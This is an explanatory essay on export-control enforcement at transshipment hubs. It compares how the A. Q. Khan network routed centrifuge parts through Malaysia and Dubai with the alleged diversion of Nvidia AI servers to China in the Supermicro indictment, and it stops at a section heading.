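# Transshipment hubs and export control enforcement: the Khan nuclear network and the diversion of AI chips to China

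## Transshipment, export controls and the limits of a state's authority abroad

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from particular buyers. Many controlled goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A large vacuum pump can be used in a factory that coats window glass or a plant that enriches uranium, and the processors that run a commercial chatbot can also run military software.

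Export controls often fail in a third country. Goods travel legally from the factory to a trading centre such as Dubai or Singapore, then go on to a buyer whom the exporting government would have refused. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan and his associates moved parts for uranium centrifuges this way until 2003. Since the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, traders have done the same with AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. In Khan's day, each government was mostly responsible for stopping such goods on its own territory, whereas the United States claims authority over advanced AI chips wherever they are.

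### One invented shipment

Suppose a German factory makes large vacuum pumps and a secret weapons programme in another country wants forty of them. If the programme ordered them directly, the factory would have to apply for an export licence, and the German licensing office would refuse it. So the programme pays a businessman to register a trading company in a port city in a third country. The company has a website, a bank account and a rented office, but its only real customer is the programme. It is a front company, a firm that buys on behalf of a hidden customer.

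The order lists the trading company as the purchaser and a local glass-coating works as the place where the pumps will run. The end user, the person or body that finally uses the goods, is the weapons programme, which appears on no document. Licensing officers know that the buyer and the end user can differ, so they ask for a signed statement of who will use the pumps and where, and the businessman provides one.

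The pumps sail to the port city, a transshipment hub, meaning a port or trading centre that receives a great deal of cargo and sends it on. Transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their final destination, is usually lawful, and ordinary container shipping depends on it. The pumps go into a free zone, where the host state lets goods land, be stored and leave again without customs duty and often with fewer formalities. The zone is still the host state's territory, and the state's police can enter it, but customs officers collect no duty there and so have less reason to open the crates.

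Three weeks later the businessman relabels the crates as irrigation parts and ships them to the weapons programme. Shipping a good on from the foreign country that first received it is called re-export, and it can be lawful. He could have lawfully sold the pumps to a glassmaker in a neighbouring country, with whatever permits the sale required. The sale to the weapons programme is diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or licensed.

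It is not obvious who broke which law. The factory may have done nothing wrong if it believed the papers. The businessman lied to a German company, but from outside Germany. Whether he committed a crime by sending the pumps onward depends on whether the port city's government controls their re-export.

The businessman can also avoid the licence altogether. Control lists describe goods by technical measurements, so he can order a pump slightly smaller than the listed size. Many governments have closed this gap, at least on paper, with a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. This control is weak because it depends on what the exporter knows, and front companies are set up to hide the real use.

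### How a supplier regime works

Germany's refusal to export a vacuum pump achieves little if an Italian factory will fill the order. Exporting states have therefore formed supplier regimes, in which they agree by consensus on what to control and leave licensing and policing to each member. The four main regimes cover nuclear trade (the Nuclear Suppliers Group), chemical and biological goods, missiles, and conventional arms with related dual-use items.

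The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a country could turn peaceful nuclear imports to military use. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975. They and the governments that joined them published guidelines in 1978, but the Group was then quiet until 1991. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues from newly released archives that it became a complete regime only in the 1990s. The Group revived because Iraq was found to have bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to build controlled ones. In 1992 it added a second set of guidelines for dual-use items, including pumps of the kind in the example. It now has 48 participating governments.

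The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes its texts through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under the name of the country that holds the chair. Its current account of itself, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), states that its guidelines are not legally binding and that each government applies them through its own legislation and alone decides its licence applications. The Group's website adds that no treaty created it and that it has no formal secretariat or general budget. IAEA inspectors verify that states keep declared nuclear material in peaceful use, but they do not police trade in equipment such as pumps. Each member state is therefore left to police exports and transit trade on its own territory under its own law.

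Under the dual-use guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the German government should obtain a statement from the end user giving the uses and locations of the pumps, and an assurance that they will not be used in a nuclear explosive activity. If the receiving country does not adhere to the guidelines, Germany should also secure a promise that the pumps will not be sent to a third country without German consent. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025), re-exports must meet the same conditions as the original sale.

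The guidelines do cover hubs. Suppliers should weigh, among other factors, the risk that goods will be sent onward because the receiving state lacks effective export and transshipment controls. For goods designed specifically for nuclear use, the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) similarly says suppliers should "consider restraint" where that risk exists. Both provisions are addressed to the seller's government, which can hold the goods back, but no member of the Group has any power over the pumps once they are in the port city.

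Shortly before Khan's network came to light, the US Government Accountability Office examined all four regimes in *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002). The report traced most of their troubles to consensus decision-making and voluntary membership. A single member can block any reform, and if a member breaks its commitments, the others can only protest. In December 2000, 32 of 34 members at a special meeting declared that a planned Russian sale of nuclear fuel to India would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia relied on a safety exemption and shipped the fuel the following month.

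GAO's findings on routine information-sharing are more directly relevant to transshipment hubs. Members of the export control regimes are supposed to tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that a buyer turned down by one country cannot get the goods from another. In each regime, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal. Some may have had few applications to refuse, but nobody could tell GAO whether that was the reason. The United States had failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group, the chemical and biological regime. The chair of one regime told GAO that even a month's delay in reporting gave a country of concern ample time to find another source.

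Members also apply the same rule differently. GAO found that under some countries' catch-all controls, prosecutors had to prove that an exporter knew for certain about the weapons use, while American prosecutors needed to show only knowledge or suspicion. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not add a catch-all control to its guidelines until 2004, although most members already had their own. Timing still varies too, because each government may adopt changes to the control lists either after the annual meeting or when the IAEA publishes them, which happens every three years, according to the group's slides for a UN meeting (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). A change that members agreed on in 2023 was not officially published until April 2026.

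All of this concerns members of the Group, and the hubs were not members. Neither the membership table in GAO's 2002 report nor the Group's current list of participants includes the United Arab Emirates (of which Dubai is part), Malaysia or Singapore. A government can adopt the guidelines without joining, and since 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to control its exports and transit trade. But the Group's members can only encourage non-members to act. GAO told the Senate in 2001 that a buyer refused in one country might get the same item from another with looser controls.

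Admitting transshipment hubs to the export control regimes seems the natural remedy, but it has drawbacks. The European Leadership Network (2023) observes that many states outside the regimes can now export sensitive technology, but that each new member makes consensus harder to reach. Membership also does not guarantee good enforcement. According to the US government, Argentina, Belarus and Russia all joined regimes without effective export control systems.

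The State Department defended the regimes. It told GAO that the report had revealed no shortcomings that mattered for nonproliferation, a judgement GAO rejected. A State Department official also credited the regimes with making weapons programmes slower and more expensive, partly by forcing them to rely on elaborate procurement networks. That is plausible, and it helps to explain why programmes buy through transshipment hubs, since one that could buy pumps openly in Germany would not need a front company in a free zone.

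### American controls that stay with the good

By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces controls on dual-use goods, applies its regulations to American goods even after they have left the United States. If a company in Singapore lawfully buys an American-made server and wants to resell it to a customer in China, it generally needs the same BIS licence that an exporter in California would need. The regulations also treat goods in transit through a third country as exports to their final destination.

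Foreign-made goods can come under the same regulations. A machine made in Japan, for example, is covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, which is 25 per cent for most destinations. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods with no American parts if they meet two conditions. The good must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also be bound for a destination or party that the rule covers, and the seller must know this or have reason to know it.

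AI chips show why the rule matters. Nvidia designs its accelerators in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of them in Taiwan, and other firms build them into servers elsewhere in Asia. A server can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia to China without entering the United States. Yet the Taiwanese plants, like nearly every advanced chip plant, depend on American machinery and design software, so BIS can require a licence for the sale.

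BIS first used the foreign direct product rule on a large scale in 2020, against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Huawei was already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that can receive controlled exports only under a licence, which is usually refused. BIS introduced a version for advanced computing chips in October 2022, and a year later extended it to sales outside China when the buyer's headquarters are in China. This is centralized enforcement, in which the United States applies its own rules to US-linked goods anywhere and punishes violators itself.

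The two models overlap, since the United States belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its re-export rules already covered American goods when Khan was trading. But most of his suppliers were not American, and no rule placed their products under US jurisdiction in the way that the foreign direct product rule does for a Taiwanese chip.

### Making a rule and enforcing it abroad

Lawyers distinguish a state's jurisdiction, or legal authority, to make rules from its jurisdiction to enforce them. The classic case is the Permanent Court of International Justice's judgment in *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927). In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck and sank a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. After the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that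 Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did aboard a French ship in international waters.

The judges in the *Lotus* case split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided it for Turkey. The court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. On its own territory, however, a state may exercise jurisdiction over acts that took place abroad, unless international law forbids it. Turkey won because its police had arrested the officer in a Turkish port. If they had boarded the *Lotus* in Marseille to seize him, they would have broken international law.

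Later lawyers have been more sceptical of the permissive part, which the 2021 essay *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law* discusses as the "Lotus rule". The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, holds in its *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018), a standard summary of the field, that a state may regulate conduct abroad only if it has a genuine connection with what it regulates. Such a connection commonly exists when the conduct affects the state's territory, involves its nationals or threatens its security.

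It is debatable whether American machinery in a Taiwanese factory gives Washington enough of a connection to control the chips made there. In 1982 Washington applied its controls to European companies that were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, and that American origin gave Washington no authority over the foreigners who held them. President Reagan lifted the measures within five months, and the legal question was never settled. For AI chips, Washington can argue that it is protecting its own security, which is a stronger ground than the origin of the tools.

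The limits on enforcement are much less disputed. Under both the *Lotus* judgment and the Restatement, a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent. American agents therefore cannot, on their own authority, search a warehouse in Singapore, seize the servers inside it or arrest the trader who owns them. BIS stations officers abroad to make end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported good is where it should be and held by the right party. In practice, the visits depend on the host government's permission.

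The United States can still act at home. It can indict the trader and arrest him if he lands in New York, as Turkey did with the French officer in the Lotus case. It can also put his company on the Entity List or fine the American firm that sold him the servers. But if the servers are about to leave Singapore, only Singapore's officers can stop them there, and they need grounds in Singapore's law.

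## How the Khan network moved centrifuge parts through Malaysia and Dubai

Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had no law that gave their officers such grounds when centrifuge parts for Libya crossed their territory in 2002 and 2003. Libya had ordered the parts from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked in the Netherlands before he went home to build Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan wanted the plant urgently after India's nuclear test of 1974. Nobody would sell it one openly, so Khan bought the equipment piece by piece from European engineers and traders. Later he and some of the same people began selling to other countries. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* dates the start of his help to Iran to 1987. In 1990 he made an offer to Iraq. Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample, but by their own account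 they received nothing. Sales to North Korea and Libya followed.

All these customers wanted a way to make highly enriched uranium. A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant pipes thousands of them together. Pakistan's first model, the P-1, has an aluminium rotor. Its successor, the P-2, has a rotor of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, so it spins faster and enriches more.

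### Two containers for Iran

Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled much of Khan's freight. Most of the public account of his work comes from what he told the Malaysian police, whose Inspector General of Police (2004) published the findings on 20 February 2004. In 1980 Tahir's family founded SMB, a Dubai company that later moved into computers. He took it over when his father died in 1985, won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory, and met Khan through that work.

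Tahir said Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. The containers went to Dubai and left there on a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. The Iranians paid about $3 million in UAE dirhams. The cash arrived in two briefcases and was kept in an apartment that Khan used as a guesthouse in Dubai.

Tahir had an interest in presenting himself as someone who merely did what Khan asked, but the deal he described fits other evidence. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks trade in weapons-related goods, lists a reported meeting in Dubai in 1987 at which Khan's associates offered Iranian officials drawings and as many as 2,000 centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein put the early shipments to Iran at 500 P-1 machines, some of them retired from Pakistan's own programme. Those machines could have made about a quarter of a bomb's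 worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. Some of Khan's goods were so poor that he had to send replacements, according to *AQ Khan Redux*, an assessment by the London defence institute RUSI. But Iran also got working examples to copy, and Albright and Hinderstein doubt that it could have learned to enrich uranium in centrifuges without the network.

### Libya's order

Libya took much longer to become a serious customer. The IAEA's closing account of the affair, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), dates Khan's first offer to January 1984. The Libyan official who heard it thought the technology was beyond his country. A second round of talks, between 1989 and 1991, ended in an agreement, but the UN Security Council placed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

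Libya and the Khan network resumed contact in 1995. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two samples of the better P-2 model. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s, later raised to 10,000, along with the pipes, pumps and power supplies to run them. Khan's associates also delivered about two of the 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride that Libya had discussed with them, and documents on how to design and build a bomb.

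A P-2 has roughly a hundred different components, so 10,000 machines required about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have produced enough uranium for about ten weapons a year, and that Libya might have assembled it in four or five years.

The network had most of the new parts made outside Pakistan, in workshops that each made what their machines could handle. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets. Tradefin Engineering, a South African company, built the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges and removes it, and tried but failed to make the steel rotors. Machine tools went from Spain and Italy through Dubai to Libya for Project 1001, a workshop that was to make more parts there. The stationary aluminium parts came from Malaysia.

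### The factory in Shah Alam

Tahir first planned to make the aluminium parts in Turkey, with a former Siemens employee named Gunas Jireh. In 2001 he instead took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. It had about 30 permanent staff and made precision parts for cars and other machines. Its parent, Scomi Group, served the oil industry, and Tahir told SCOPE that the parts were for oil and gas customers in Dubai. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time.

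Tahir also supplied a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father, Friedrich, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. From April 2002 Urs set up British, French and Taiwanese machine tools and oversaw the work. He took back the drawings whenever the staff finished a part, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his personnel file.

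SCOPE bought the metal, 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes, in Singapore from Bikar Metal, a subsidiary of a German company. The police stated that none of it was on a control list. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), the Washington research group where Albright and Hinderstein worked, obtained hundreds of Bikar's invoices, delivery notices and faxes. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* traces the aluminium to suppliers in Europe and Russia and notes that some of the goods were on international dual-use lists. ISIS was also struck by how openly the buyers and sellers corresponded.

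Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent 14 types of finished parts to Dubai in four shipments. The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. Experts at Malaysia's atomic energy board lent support to this conclusion when they looked at police photographs of the parts and said that the parts could belong to many industrial or even household machines.

There are also reasons for doubt. *N-trading*, a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, identifies Scomi's owner as the son of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, then Malaysia's prime minister, so the police were investigating the prime minister's family. Scomi said at the time that a statement by the American official John Bolton had cleared it. Five years later, the United States sanctioned Scomi's chief executive.

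### Dubai and the false destinations

All four shipments went to a Dubai firm called Aryash Trading Company. An earlier packing list, from August 2002, named another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries. Peter Griffin, a British engineer who had long supplied Khan, is believed to have owned it at one time. Tinner had that consignment sent to a third Dubai firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The police found no document at SCOPE that mentioned Libya. On paper, the goods had reached their buyer, and SCOPE could truthfully say that it had exported them to Dubai.

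Albright and Hinderstein write that workshops sent parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and that the network repackaged them there for Libya. The network used similar methods to supply Pakistan. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) describes how two members in South Africa obtained German flow meters for Pakistan's enrichment plants by taking genuine old orders from an innocent South African company and changing the equipment listed on them. The meters went to South Africa, the destination on the forms, and then to Dubai for onward shipment. Fitzpatrick, who had edited a dossier on Khan for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), lists 15 such methods, including paying up to 50 per cent above the market price and hiding one critical item in a long list of useless ones.

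President George W. Bush publicly disclosed the network's Dubai operation on 11 February 2004 in *Remarks at the National Defense University* (Bush, 2004). He described Tahir as Khan's deputy and as the network's chief financial officer, money launderer and shipping agent, and said Tahir had used SMB Computers as a front for moving centrifuge parts. A day later, the Taipei Times (2004) found bewildered salesmen and technicians at the firm's headquarters. A working computer business was probably better cover than an empty office, because it had an ordinary reason to send and receive crates.

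Tahir's rank is less certain. The Malaysian police described a loose network with no head or deputy head, and the IISS study also found a loose web of suppliers and middlemen, many of whom made their own deals. If that is right, arresting Khan and Tahir would not necessarily stop the others.

### The seizure of the *BBC China*

American and British intelligence officers identified one of the Malaysian consignments, followed it to Dubai and watched it being loaded onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship. After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, German and Italian authorities stopped it. On 4 October 2003 officials searched it in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five 40-foot containers. The manifest listed used machine parts. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them.

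The Malaysian police published a list of nine kinds of part from the containers, totaling 25,442 pieces. The list included 2,208 casings and 2,208 molecular pumps, which help hold the vacuum around the spinning rotor. If each machine needs one casing, the cargo had enough for a little over a fifth of Libya's order. But the cargo included no rotating parts. IAEA inspectors reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) that Libya had not received any rotating parts for the 10,000 machines. The L-2 parts (the agency's name for the P-2 type in Libya) that they examined in January 2004 were still in unopened boxes.

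Tahir told the police that the same ship also carried an aluminium casting and a dynamo from Jireh for Project 1001, and that nobody stopped them. Two weeks later, he said, he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from another Turkish supplier, Selim Alguadis, through Dubai to Libya without trouble. The IAEA found that one container of centrifuge parts had escaped the seizure and reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the Libyan government had renounced its weapons programme. Libya itself reported the container. An expert close to the investigation told Reuters, in a story carried by Business Recorder, that these parts had come from Turkey via Dubai.

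### What the law required along the route

The 2008 IAEA report names 13 countries from which the network drew parts and equipment for the Libyan order, and their laws differed widely.

Pakistan had rules on nuclear exports by the time of the Libyan deal. Lin, in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, describes regulations from 1998 to 2000 that required a certificate from the atomic energy commission before anyone exported nuclear equipment. Agencies under the Ministry of Defence were automatically exempt. Lin found no sign that Khan relied on the exemption, which he didn't need because nobody was checking what he sent. The containers for Iran had left before any of these regulations appeared.

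In Singapore, Bikar's sale of aluminium to a Malaysian machine shop looked like ordinary trade. Singapore's first dedicated law on strategic goods took effect only in January 2003, after SCOPE had shipped some of its parts. The Malaysian police argued that if the metal was on a control list, Bikar should have reported the sale to the German government. It is unclear what Germany could have done about metal that a Singapore company may have bought in Russia and sold in Malaysia.

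Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover the parts, so SCOPE could export them without a licence. Malaysia belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but inspections under the treaty did not extend to machinery. It had not signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access and requires reports on exports of listed nuclear equipment. The police said the protocol would not have covered the parts anyway because they were basic components, but this is doubtful, since the protocol's list, which follows that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, includes molecular pumps and casings specially made for centrifuges. A factory in a country belonging to the group would therefore have needed a licence to export the same parts made from the same drawings.

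The goods could move even more freely through the UAE. The Wisconsin Project's chronology of Emirati strategic trade law begins in August 2007, when the country first controlled exports and re-exports of strategic goods. Dubai had opened the Jebel Ali Free Zone in 1985 and another free zone beside its airport in 1996. The UAE did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until September 1995, around or after the time that Tahir sent the containers to Iran. The UAE had no export controls on such goods before 2007, so re-exporting centrifuge parts did not break any, though a false description on a ship's manifest may have broken ordinary customs rules.

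By contrast, the supplying states of Germany, Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa and Britain all belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had undertaken to license such equipment. There the network either lied about the end user or dealt in goods that fell just outside the control lists. According to Fitzpatrick, Griffin boasted that his shipments always obeyed the export controls of the day, and that may have been true of much of what he sent. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Nuclear Black Markets*, his testimony to Congress on the IISS dossier, said that the network had broken no laws in some of the countries Khan exploited.

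### What happened to the participants

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, apologised to the nation and received a pardon from President Pervez Musharraf shortly afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. He remained under house arrest. Pakistan detained several of his colleagues but had prosecuted none by early 2005, and it did not let foreign investigators question Khan in person. Parliament passed a new export control act in September 2004 with prison terms of up to 14 years, but the foreign minister said it would not apply to past acts.

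Malaysia and the UAE took little further action. Malaysia cleared SCOPE and held Tahir without trial under a security law until 2008. UAE officials looked into Griffin and his son Paul, who had taken over Gulf Technical Industries, but Albright and Hinderstein did not include the UAE among the ten countries they listed as having prosecutions under way.

Courts in the supplying states went further, though slowly. South African police arrested Johan Meyer of Tradefin in September 2004, and he admitted knowing that his equipment was for an enrichment plant. His testimony led to other arrests. Two of those arrested, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, made a plea agreement in September 2007, cited in ISIS's *Libya* (2010), and received suspended sentences. German police arrested Urs Tinner in October 2004, and Swiss police arrested Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, a month later. A German court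 convicted Lerch in 2008. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer* describes the successful Swiss prosecution of three members of the Tinner family, which ended in 2012 without any of them going back to prison.

In 2001, a British court had already convicted Abu Bakar Siddiqui, an exporter and alleged agent of Khan's, of illegally sending high-strength aluminium and other goods to Pakistan. British investigators also examined the Griffins, and Turkey opened a case against Turkish suppliers.

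Fitzpatrick told Congress that only a handful of the roughly 40 people investigators had publicly linked to Khan were in prison by mid-2007. He blamed light sentences, governments that did not regard export offences as serious crimes, and the difficulty of turning intelligence into evidence that courts would accept.

In its *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), dated 12 January 2009, the State Department belatedly announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies. Dawn published most of the names, including Khan, Tahir, both Griffins, Alguadis, two Turkish electrical companies and Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, Scomi's chief executive. The sanctions could hurt anyone with money or customers in America but did not put anyone in prison, and within a month a Pakistani court had ended Khan's house arrest. Washington lifted the sanctions on Tahir at his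 request in December 2019, according to the State Department's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu BSA Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions* (2019).

### Whether weak hub law was the cause

Many accounts blame the hubs. Fitzpatrick told Congress that the network had put its workshops and transshipment centres in countries with weak export control laws. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* similarly describes Khan's people as skilled at finding such places, and names Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa. A British case supports this view. In May 1999 customs officers seized up to 20 tonnes of components, including high-grade aluminium, that Siddiqui was allegedly about to ship to Dubai. British law let the officers hold the cargo, and Dubai had no comparable law.

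Weak law is a less convincing explanation of where the network settled, though. Tahir's family was trading in Dubai years before he met Khan. He had married a Malaysian in 1998 and held permanent residence in Malaysia. His first choice for the aluminium parts was Turkey, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Albright and Hinderstein write that the network chose each workshop according to the part it needed and the equipment and materials involved. Eight of the 13 countries on the IAEA's list, including South Africa, belonged to the Group at the time. Working through Malaysia and Dubai probably made the business safer and easier, but the network also operated for years in countries that had promised to stop such trade.

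Western governments seem to have known a great deal about the network and held back. Albright and Hinderstein report that Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, but that the suspicion led to little action. In 1996 the German government warned its exporters about Iranian buyers in Dubai. By 2000 American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. President George W. Bush said that intelligence officers had spent several years following its members, recording their conversations and tracking its transactions.

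This matters most for the Libyan order, because nearly all of it was shipped after 2000. Parts began to arrive in Libya in large quantities in December 2002, ten months before the seizure, and SCOPE sent its four shipments in the same period. Albright and Hinderstein attribute about 15 per cent of the parts for Libya to SCOPE's factory. If they mean 15 per cent of the whole order, that is some 150,000 parts, far more than the 25,442 that the police listed from the *BBC China*. Much of SCOPE's output may therefore have got through before the seizure.

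The agencies may have had a source inside the factory. The Wilson Center reports that the CIA penetrated a Malaysian company that was making centrifuge parts. According to some reports cited by ISIS, Tinner was working for the CIA as early as 2000 or 2001, before he went to Malaysia, but Swiss prosecutors gave a different date for his formal employment. ISIS analysts think Bikar's papers are relevant to this question because they show that Tinner took care that the aluminium was good enough for centrifuges. An agent trying to sabotage the order would be unlikely to do that, though one protecting his cover might.

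The agencies had reasons to wait. An early arrest would have prompted Khan's other customers to hide, and the agencies wanted to identify his suppliers and buyers first. Bush presented the operation as a success, and Libya did give up its programme two months after the seizure, although talks had begun before it. Waiting did less harm in Libya than it might have, because the rotors never arrived, but it did much more in Iran, which had its centrifuges by the mid-1990s and learned to build more.

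It seems that weak law in the hubs made the network's work easy, and that decisions in Washington and London help explain why it lasted after 2000. There is less evidence that the two governments deliberately let it continue in the 1990s. Officials could suspect the network without knowing which container to open, and much of the blame for those years belongs to Pakistan, which let Khan send what he liked.

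The two explanations also depend on each other. A Malaysian export law in 2002 would not have helped much by itself. The country's nuclear experts could not recognise the parts in photographs, so officers would have needed a tip. According to the Malaysian police, the CIA and MI6 came to ask for their help on 10 November 2003, five weeks after the search in Taranto and about three months after SCOPE's last shipment.

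## How AI chips reach China through Southeast Asia and the UAE

Khan's associates had to find workshops to make most of their cargo, but the traders who send AI chips to China buy a finished product. AI accelerators are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Smugglers most want Nvidia's, including the A100, H100, H200 and the newer B200 and B300. Customers usually buy them inside servers, which firms such as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) assemble and sell. A smuggler needs little more than a company in a trading hub that can plausibly order servers and a warehouse to repackage them in.

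The limits on sales to China, in force since October 2022, have changed several times. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Washington extended the licence requirement in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. Dent's *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (2026) reports that smuggling has apparently continued even though Washington has relaxed its limits.

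From October 2023 these rules covered Chinese-headquartered buyers everywhere, but until November 2026 an exporter could send a server to a Malaysian or Singaporean company without a licence. The Biden administration published a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but BIS never enforced it. In the invented case of the vacuum pumps, a German official read the false end-user statement before the goods left. When a trader named a Malaysian buyer for an Nvidia server, no official reviewed the claim before export, and the seller's own staff decided whether to believe him.

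### The Supermicro indictment

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan say that a co-founder of Supermicro deceived the company's compliance staff. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who helped found Supermicro in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who was general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The US Department of Justice's public summary, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns its people.

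The alleged scheme began around October 2023, when Washington tightened its controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors identify only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Nobody involved had a licence to export them there. Like Aryash Trading in Dubai, which filled the same role for the Malaysian centrifuge parts, Company-1 was the last buyer named in the paperwork.

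Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Fortune (2026) described the charge as a conspiracy to smuggle all of them, but prosecutors have given a definite figure for only a smaller part. They say that at least $510 million worth of servers, all assembled in the United States, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say that Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it bought, and that most of the servers ended up in China. If they are right, between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China, the range Epoch AI uses in its calculations.

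*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts that Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its servers.

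The conspirators also filled Company-1's rented warehouses with dummy servers, replicas that did not work. Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the real servers had gone to China by then. Since the replicas did not work, the auditors presumably counted boxes and read labels without switching any servers on.

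Some of the same dummies were used again in December 2025, shortly before an end-use check by the US Commerce Department. On 18 December, warehouse surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unboxing them. The two men used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they put on the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in Supermicro's packaging. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

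Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it, and he is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. No court has yet tested the $2.5 billion figure or the case against the two Supermicro executives.

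Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the accused men had deceived the company, and its independent directors opened an investigation. The prosecutors' account partly supports him, since much of the alleged effort went into fooling Supermicro's staff. But one of the accused was a board member, and Fortune notes that the company had violated export-control regulations before.

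### Five other American cases

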